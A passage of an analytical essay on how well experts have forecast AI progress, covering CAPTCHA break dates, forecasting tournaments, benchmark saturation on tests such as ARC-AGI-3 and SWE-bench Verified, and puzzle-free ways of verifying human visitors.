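| Models will keep failing at ordered icons | Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | 20% of puzzles | 56% on a similar puzzle | 6 months | Too slow |
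| A "persistent" gap will protect Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | None | An agent solved 54.5% of the puzzles from 15 of the 27 types | 7 months | Too slow |

Five forecasts were too slow, five were right and two were too fast. Two are untestable, and one is still open. Some of these verdicts are judgement calls. Malik's two forecasts from November 2002 had no dates, for example, so a stricter marker would call both untestable.

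All five forecasts that were too slow were about a defence the forecaster had designed or recommended, while none of the five that came true were.

### Why almost none of this can be scored

Forecasters usually mark a prediction with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Here are two examples:

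- 90% on an event that happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 90% on an event that doesn't happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Even a good forecaster sometimes gives 90% to something that doesn't happen, so people compare forecasters by their average score over many questions.

No forecast in the table can get a Brier score, because none came with a probability of being right. Asirra's "1 in 54,000" is the share of attempts that a program was supposed to pass, not the experts' confidence in that forecast, which nobody recorded. If they had been 90% sure that no program would beat 60% accuracy within a year, they would have scored 0.81, compared with 0.36 if they had been 60% sure (lower is better).

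Most of the forecasts also lack a date, though Turing's has one.

### Lifetimes as survival data

The lifetimes of the tests can be analysed even though the forecasts can't be scored. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who leave a study before it ends, and they use the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Here it gives the share of tests still unbroken at age *t*:

S(*t*) = the product, over every age up to *t* at which a test broke, of (1 − *d*/*n*)

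where *d* is the number that broke at that age and *n* is the number that had lasted until then and were still under observation.

Five tests in the record have fairly clear dates for their launch and first break. Asirra lasted five months, the Next-Gen puzzles seven, EZ-Gimpy between nine and 20, reCAPTCHA's picture grids at most about two years, and Hotmail's arcs a little over three years. The estimated share of tests still unbroken therefore falls by 20 percentage points with each break, from 100% to zero. The median lifetime is between nine and 20 months.

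We count PessimalPrint as surviving only until someone competent last tested it. That was its designers' own trial before publication, so it adds nothing to the estimate. Counting it as having survived for 25 years would raise the estimated share of CAPTCHAs lasting more than four years from zero to 17%, only because nobody attacked it.

The median has its own problem, since these five tests are on the list because somebody broke them. The method also assumes that tests drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to their strength, but attackers probably prefer tests that are popular or look weak. The 13 tests that fell in the 2011 survey can't be added, because their break dates are unreliable. So nine to 20 months is a rough guide to how long a test lasts once capable people want to break it, not to how long CAPTCHAs last in general.

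### What the verdicts could mean

The obvious conclusion is that experts underestimate machines. Their errors were large, most clearly on Hotmail's test and Asirra. If the errors were random, some designers should have overestimated machines and given up on tests that would have held for years. The table has no such case, but these cases may be missing because a designer who gives up on a test has nothing to publish.

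Designers can answer that they had the direction right and promised only temporary safety. The 2003 definition refers to current programs, and Blum expected machines to solve every such problem in time. A website may also benefit from a test that lasts only a year, if the test is cheap to install. I find this defense convincing for Blum's group, but it doesn't cover anyone who wrote "for many years" or "persistent". It also makes the forecast much less useful, because a prediction that a test will fail eventually can't be proved wrong and doesn't tell a website owner when to have a replacement ready.

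A sceptic could say the table supports no general conclusion. Fifteen forecasts is a small sample, and several come from the same people. Designers mostly judged their own work, choosing the programs, the puzzles and the volunteers. Researchers are also much more likely to publish a successful attack than a failed one. If designers made ten claims and half of them held, but only the broken tests led to papers, we would see only the five wrong claims.

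Some attackers, including the Stanford team in 2011, reported every test they tried, so selective publication can't fully explain the attacks' success. Skilled attacks on popular text CAPTCHAs did usually succeed.

The record therefore supports a narrow version of the first conclusion, that people who design or recommend a defence tend to overestimate how long it will withstand a serious attack. It can't show how often AI experts in general underestimate how fast AI will progress, because hardly anybody asked these people about anything except the tests they designed or recommended.

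### The contest of 2021

Forecasts with dates and probabilities are better evidence of how well experts forecast in general. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest to predict AI progress on four benchmarks. Two of them were MATH, a set of problems from maths competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether programs could understand video and whether they could classify images altered to fool them. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

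In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first results with the forecasts. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, but the best system reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress on video was somewhat faster than they expected, and progress on the altered images somewhat slower.

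The miss on MATH was so large partly because of luck. A new model called Minerva scored the 50.3% on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score on record at closing would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been slightly too high.

A second forecast suggests that the surprise was real nonetheless. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one in four chance that programs would be above 50.3% by then. Programs reached that score four years earlier. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought this might have caused his miss on MMLU, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

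AI researchers probably wouldn't have done any better. Steinhardt himself was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so both were near the middle of his range. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

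The experts did better this time, though on only two questions, which he acknowledged is not many. The experts he had considered worse than the forecasters in 2022 had given their opinions in hallway conversations. Those who wrote down numbers, with a small reward for being right, did fairly well. The opinions that Blum's group collected in 2002 and the informal poll behind Asirra were closer to the hallway conversations.

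### Tournaments and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a larger comparison in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on subjects such as AI and climate change and others *superforecasters*, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

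| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasts on the Olympiad question work out to Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

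These four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because they all came from rapid improvement in language models. One mistake about language models was enough to produce all four bad scores. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. So these forecasters underestimated AI in particular rather than technology in general.

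Surveys cover far more researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues started the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016 and have repeated it several times. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents give a few year-probability pairs for each milestone. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, so a headline such as "50% by 2050" partly reflects the analysts' choices.

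In December 2024 the survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, roughly 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

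That would be a much bigger miss than any in the CAPTCHA record, but how bad it looks depends on how the question is framed. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives a 60% chance that AI will help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. If the September solution holds up, this yes-or-no forecast gets a respectable score of 0.16, even though the event came 14 years before the deadline. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027, which would score 0.86.

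### FrontierMath and the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems whose answers a computer can check. Several groups predicted AI scores on it, and they didn't all make the same mistake.

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

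| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | Around the end of 2024 | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | August 2025 | 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the forecast the survey's readers had made months earlier for the end of 2025, but he was still more optimistic than most of the panel. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the earlier rate, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two.

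The survey's respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This optimism doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because Epoch AI found that respondents who expected such machines later were about as accurate as the rest.

Todd also blames the way he read the scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when the same rate of progress would have taken 10% to 20%. On that scale, 2025 was the more dramatic year for FrontierMath, since going from 2% to 40.7% takes more than four doublings and going from there to 94% takes little more than one. (The scale stops being much use near the top, because no score can double past 100%.)

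Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He is scoring his own forecasts, as the CAPTCHA designers did, but he reports his failures in detail. His formal forecasts included a second clear miss, on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. He predicted that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% a year earlier.

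The panel's most recent forecasts about capabilities are from April and May 2026, as a later round, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes and cybercrime. One question was about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of an expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3.

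The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That figure already represented most of the progress the experts had expected for the whole year. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track. If he is right, the panel again underestimated the pace of progress, even though it was forecasting only eight months ahead and could see the recent trend.

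In the same round, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that does better than 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date of that agreement was 2050. The 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA also relied on expert agreement. A vote gives the question a clear answer, but forecasters then have to predict both the technology and other people's opinions of it. Such questions are also easy to misread. The institute had to correct its account of an earlier one, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

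### Forecasts that were too fast

The AI Digest respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the result was 80.9%. Some had reasoned that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Staff at the AI Futures Project, who are known for predicting very rapid progress, did well overall in the same survey. But the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that three of them did worst on questions where they had expected too much, on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research.

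In February 2025, a small prediction market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, gave a 59% chance of a score of 50% or more. The best score by that date was 40.7%.

Predictions about jobs and business have often expected change too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. The annual State of AI Report (2026) marked ten of its own predictions from 2025 and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. One miss was the prediction that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents.

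The ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", so bold forecasts are overrepresented in it, just as tests that failed are overrepresented in papers about broken CAPTCHAs. Someone who read only the ledger would think that experts expect too much of AI, while someone who read only the CAPTCHA papers would think they expect too little.

Forecasts of AI's effects have been both too high and too low. Von Ahn, in his two forecasts of 2024, was probably too cautious about what AI could do and too quick to assume that websites would respond. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue, however, were too low. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.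 The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed an earlier set of Metaculus questions about AI and found that the forecasts narrowly beat chance, with no clear pattern behind the biggest misses.

### Which causes carry over

Baird went wrong partly by extending the slow trend in OCR. Recent forecasters made almost the opposite mistake. In the 2022 tournament, individuals failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The people who underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, tended to say that it looked hard instead of extending the trend. Todd would have done better by trusting the recent trend completely. Extending a trend can therefore work well, but it matters whether the trend comes from people who are really trying to do the task being forecast, which Baird's did not.

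A new benchmark may have no trend to extend. In 2021 hardly anyone had tried MATH, and scores were very low. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after their release. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Von Ahn and colleagues had reasoned from chess in much the same way.

New methods from outside the field explain fewer of the surprises than one might expect. Google's house-number network was one such method, but the attacks on Hotmail's arcs and Asirra needed only simple or standard tools. Before his second forecast for MATH, Steinhardt listed the improvements he thought might raise the score, and most of them happened. His main omission was that future models would train on more data. The advances that surprised forecasters mostly came from inside AI research, and somebody who followed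 the work closely could have named many of them. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament may have followed it less closely. Their first forecasts for MATH did not account for Minerva, and they raised them a lot once they knew about it.

The CAPTCHA lesson that best applies to other AI forecasts is to ask the people who would attempt the task, as Malik's forecast for EZ-Gimpy showed. One entrant in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament declined to answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. Skill at reading trends could not have matched that knowledge. But being an AI researcher isn't enough. The researchers whose forecast for solving a Millennium problem was 2054 had all published at top conferences, but presumably few were working on a system that might solve one, just as the experts consulted about Asirra weren't trying to break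 it.

However, the people best placed to know now often run companies that sell AI. Malik, by contrast, had little to gain by exaggerating how easily he could beat Yahoo's puzzle. Two of the four misses in the ledger, about code and agents in the workforce, came from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Todd suggests discounting such forecasts instead of ignoring them. When a company leader says that something will happen in six months, he would expect it in six to 18 months.

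## What CAPTCHAs and saturated benchmarks have in common

Most of the dated forecasts in the previous section were about benchmark scores. Benchmarks go through much the same cycle as CAPTCHAs. A designer looks for tasks that current programs fail and publishes them, which gives skilled people a reason to write programs that solve them. When programs succeed, the designer releases a harder version.

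This cycle makes progress hard to forecast, because a test that contains only tasks that today's programs fail gives a distorted picture of what they can do.

### Keeping only the questions that models miss

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its organisers tried every candidate question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The Next-Gen CAPTCHAs went through a similar but less strict filter.

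Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions. Today's model always gets the 600 easy ones right, gets the 300 medium ones right half the time, and never gets the 100 hard ones right. It scores about 75%. The designer keeps the 250 questions it missed, 150 medium and 100 hard. Then a new model comes out that gets the medium questions right 80% of the time and the hard ones 20%.

| | All 1,000 questions | The 250 that the old model missed |
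|---|---|---|
| Old model, first run | 75% | 0% |
| Old model, second run | 75% | 30% |
| New model | 86% | 56% |

The new model scores 11 points higher than the old one on the full set, but on the filtered test the score rises from 0% to 56%. Rerunning the old model would have produced more than half of that increase, because some of its misses were bad luck. The rest of the increase is larger than 11 points because the filter removed the 600 questions on which no model could improve.

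Models miss many benchmark questions that they can answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded questions from several benchmarks. Of the questions that the median model missed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it answered 64% correctly under at least one other wording and 28% correctly under most wordings.

Keeping only the questions a model misses also raises the share of faulty questions. If 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key and a model gets 90% of the others right, it misses 98 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% in the full set to 17% in the filtered test. *From Small to Large* (2026) found signs of this among 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. One question referred to a figure that the dataset didn't contain, and in another a typing error had corrupted the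 correct option. No doctor reviewed the questions, so we don't know how many of the 107 are faulty.

A filtered benchmark can therefore mislead forecasters by making models look hopeless at first and, later, by making progress seem to stall when only the faulty questions are left unsolved.

### How long benchmarks last

Researchers had noticed benchmarks levelling off well before the current models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite Ott and colleagues (2022) as an earlier description of the pattern, but one that gave no numerical test for saturation. They propose one themselves and apply it to 60 text benchmarks. It compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

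*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

SE is the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. If the gap is small compared with SE, the index is close to 1 and the benchmark no longer separates the leading models. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

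The count of 29 depends heavily on the researchers' decision to treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which they made to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. For a test with 500 questions on which the best model scores 81% and the fifth best 77%, their method gives an index of about 0.9, but counting all 500 questions would give 0.09. When they tried counting every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, though the ranking changed little. So the study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

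About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The researchers included only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, so tests that people abandoned early are probably missing. CAPTCHAs that nobody attacked present the same problem in reverse. The study also measured saturation at only one point in time, so it can't provide a median lifetime to compare with the nine to 20 months estimated for CAPTCHAs.

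Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added. Keeping the test questions secret didn't seem to help, but this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts, such as ARC-AGI, were less saturated than others of similar age.

### ARC-AGI

Among well-known benchmarks, the ARC-AGI series is the most like a CAPTCHA. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. In it, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid.

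*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks. Scores hardly moved until 2024, when the winning entry reached 53.5%. (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 55.5%.) OpenAI's o3 scored higher still, and in March 2025 the designers released a second version, whose tasks take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. That year's winner scored 24% on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026, and the best reached 91.25%. Contest entries have to run offline, so larger commercial models could have reached that level sooner.

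The third version, from March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The best model scored about 0.5% at launch. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score in July as 7.78%. On 3 September, a little over five months after launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% under standard conditions.

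Part of this jump comes from the scoring rule. The score for each level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. A model can earn slightly more than full marks for a level, but not for a whole game. A model that needs five times as many actions as the person gets 4%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. Models that need more actions get nothing once they reach ARC Prize's cutoff, which is about five times the typical human number. Going from five times to twice the human number adds 21 points, and going from twice to equal adds another 75. Asirra's requirement of correct answers on twelve photographs had a similar effect.

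The software around the model mattered as much as the scoring. Under the standard conditions, a model keeps between moves only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

| Model | Standard conditions | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

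OpenAI had found the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 defined in advance what would count as beating it, which hardly any CAPTCHA designer did. A system has to match human efficiency, on average, in private games it has not seen before. GPT-6.2 Astra meets that criterion with the adapter. Under the standard conditions no model does, and Claude Fable 5.2 comes closest with 81.2%. I think the adapter result is the better guide to what the models can do, since people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. But the paper had ruled out added software for official scores, so a forecaster who bet on the official score could fairly say that it is still an open question whether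 machines have beaten ARC-AGI-3.

Some shortcuts worked on ARC-AGI-3, as they had on CAPTCHAs. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) reported in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that a search program with no training solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels across the six games of a preview version, far more than agents based on leading language models. Hand-written software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. By the standard used earlier for CAPTCHAs, the higher score is evidence about one puzzle, not about a general ability.

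The designers also suspect that companies' models have trained on ARC-like tasks, on purpose or by accident. When they tested Gemini 3 on the older grids, its reasoning used the series' colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, though nobody had told it the code. Because a program can check the answers, a developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them and learn from the solutions. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on spatial CAPTCHAs this way. A fourth version of ARC-AGI is due in early 2027.

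### SWE-bench Verified

Leaks and faulty questions did more damage to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in published software and hidden tests check whether the fixes work. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. Over the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines why.

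OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description had left out.

That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the leading model was already at 80.9%. Progress probably seemed to slow mostly because there were few fair problems left to solve. The 84% limit also changes how we should judge AI Digest's forecast from the previous section. Respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, which is more than an honest solver could get, so their error was at least partly about the test rather than about AI progress.

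The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 had trouble with. As in the earlier example, this filter raises the share of faulty problems.

Models did have information that the problems didn't give them. The problems and their fixes come from public code, and OpenAI got models from three companies (itself, Anthropic and Google) to reproduce details of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of these, it recalled the release notes of a later version of the software, which named the option that the hidden test required.

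OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it has an interest in how people read the scores. But it was criticising a test it had built, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

The benchmark had lasted 18 months. No CAPTCHA in this history failed in quite this way, because a CAPTCHA makes a new challenge for each visitor, so there is no fixed list of answers to memorize. The closest case is the early version of PIX, which used a database of labelled pictures.

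### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real, paid freelance projects, and judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

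Anyone who read 2.5% as a sign that such work was decades away made the same mistake as those who read years of failure on crowded letters the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and that mistakes are independent. Then a score of 2.5% corresponds to getting about 83% of the steps right, 21% to about 92%, and 41.3% to about 96%. Going from 83% to 96% removes about three-quarters of the mistakes, which is a big improvement but far less dramatic than a sixteenfold rise in the score.

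The score is also easier to interpret than most. A client was willing to pay for each project, so the test would be informative even if models had done well on it from the start. Agents still may not do 41% of freelance work soon, for the same reasons that popular websites kept using distorted text for ten years.

### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026, tasks that people find easy and models fail had become harder to find. The website for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday puzzles, used to carry the claim that ordinary people outperformed every model. That claim is now crossed out. The human score it relied on, 83.7%, came from nine people.

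*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models do easy things. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%.

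Repetition alone could produce a drop of that size. If mistakes are independent, a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 85% to 92% of the time. These models got every family right when they had several tries, so the lower figure is not a sign of a hidden inability. But it is more relevant to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. Other recent tests found similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on visual questions by cause and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. One advance in perception could therefore let models solve many puzzles, and many models could make that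 advance at about the same time.

The designers looked for failures, so these percentages don't measure how often models misread pictures in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if such a failure would seem absurd. This filter is much looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, so models can still score 98% on the test. A question that every model gets right 96% of the time would pass the filter more than half the time, because one mistake in 20 tries is enough.

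Google also started a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that leading models fail, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. If those tasks go into a second version of the exam, its first scores will probably understate the models' abilities.

### Where CAPTCHAs and benchmarks differ

A success rate of a few per cent is enough to break a CAPTCHA, whereas a benchmark is most useful when the best models score somewhere in the middle. A benchmark can stay useful even after models surpass human performance, as long as it still distinguishes between them. A CAPTCHA will therefore usually fail years before a benchmark made of the same tasks saturates, so the lifetime of one is a poor guide to the lifetime of the other.

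A CAPTCHA also has to be quick, machine-graded and passable by nearly everyone, whereas a benchmark can take hours, require a doctorate and be marked by human judges. Even ARC-AGI-3, which is advertised as having only games that people can solve, accepted a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. A sign-up form could not use a test that turned away eight customers in ten. For random play, however, the designers set a limit of one success in 10,000 tries per level, the same rate as Microsoft's old goal for CAPTCHAs.

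The attackers have different budgets too. A spammer needs each pass to cost a fraction of a cent at most, but GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. Benchmark scores therefore show what is possible at almost any price, and an attack cheap enough for spammers can come much later. Benchmark contestants are also paid to publish, with ARC Prize giving out nearly $1 million in 2026, while spammers profit from keeping quiet. This makes the dates when benchmarks are beaten more reliable than those for CAPTCHAs, except where scores come from leaked answers.

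### What designers should publish in advance

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide at the outset when to revise or retire a benchmark. That would help, but designers who want people to learn from a benchmark's saturation need to publish more than a retirement date.

The most useful addition would be the scores on the questions the filter removed. In the example at the start of this section, anyone who saw 75% beside 0% would have known the model was close to passing. Designers could also run the filtering model a second time on the questions they kept, which takes little effort and shows how many of its misses were due to chance. Better still, they could include a random sample of unfiltered questions in the benchmark and report the two scores separately.

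*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about pictures, suggests establishing, independently of model results, that people can solve a task. This keeps the claim that a task is easy for people separate from the claim that it is hard for machines. The designer should say how many people took the test, who they were and how often they passed, since a test taken by nine people, or passed by two out of ten, can support only a modest claim.

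Someone should also check a random sample of the answers before release, including those that models get right, and publish the highest score an honest solver could reach. Forecasters would then have known that an honest solver could not reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified. The designer should also specify the software, the number of tries and the budget. Otherwise, two people could disagree about whether the same model has beaten ARC-AGI-3.

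Benchmark designers could also hold back a second set of tasks, written by different people, that tests the same ability in another form. Comparing a model's scores on both would help show whether it has gained the ability or only learned to pass the main test.

Finally, designers should write down what they expect. For example, they could write, "We give a 30% chance that a commercially available model will score above 50% by the end of 2027, at under $10 a task. If one does, we were wrong to think that this task needs a new kind of system." Such a forecast takes a few minutes to write, and anyone can later calculate its Brier score. It would also record what the designers believed the test measured before anyone had a reason to change their mind.

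## Verifying humans without a puzzle

Udi Manber of Yahoo told Robinson in 2002 that the real difficulty was "how to tell that somebody is the same person", which a puzzle can't show. Yahoo was already trying other ways to detect whether many solutions came from one source. By November 2026 the best models were not far behind people even on puzzles built to defeat them, and companies were offering several ways to check visitors without a puzzle.

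Some of these methods assume that programs lack an ability, such as moving a mouse the way a person does, and they can stop working as AI improves. The others assume that attackers can't get enough of something scarce, such as phones, irises or entries in a government's records. Better models don't increase the supply of these, so methods of this second kind fail instead when people steal, rent or fake them.

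### Scoring behaviour and browsers

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor nothing. A script on the page collects information about the browser and how the visitor uses it, and Google returns a score between 0.0 and 1.0. The website decides what to do with the score, and the default threshold for letting a visitor through is 0.5. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers Turnstile. It checks the browser in the background and shows at most a checkbox. According to Cloudflare, its broader system uses browser, device and account signals to score every request, and a site can then allow, block or slow down the visitor.

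Visitors save the time a puzzle would take, but a company watches how they use the page and may connect the visit to their account. Someone who blocks scripts or uses an unusual browser can look suspicious. If the site rejects anyone with a low score, that person doesn't get a puzzle as a second chance.

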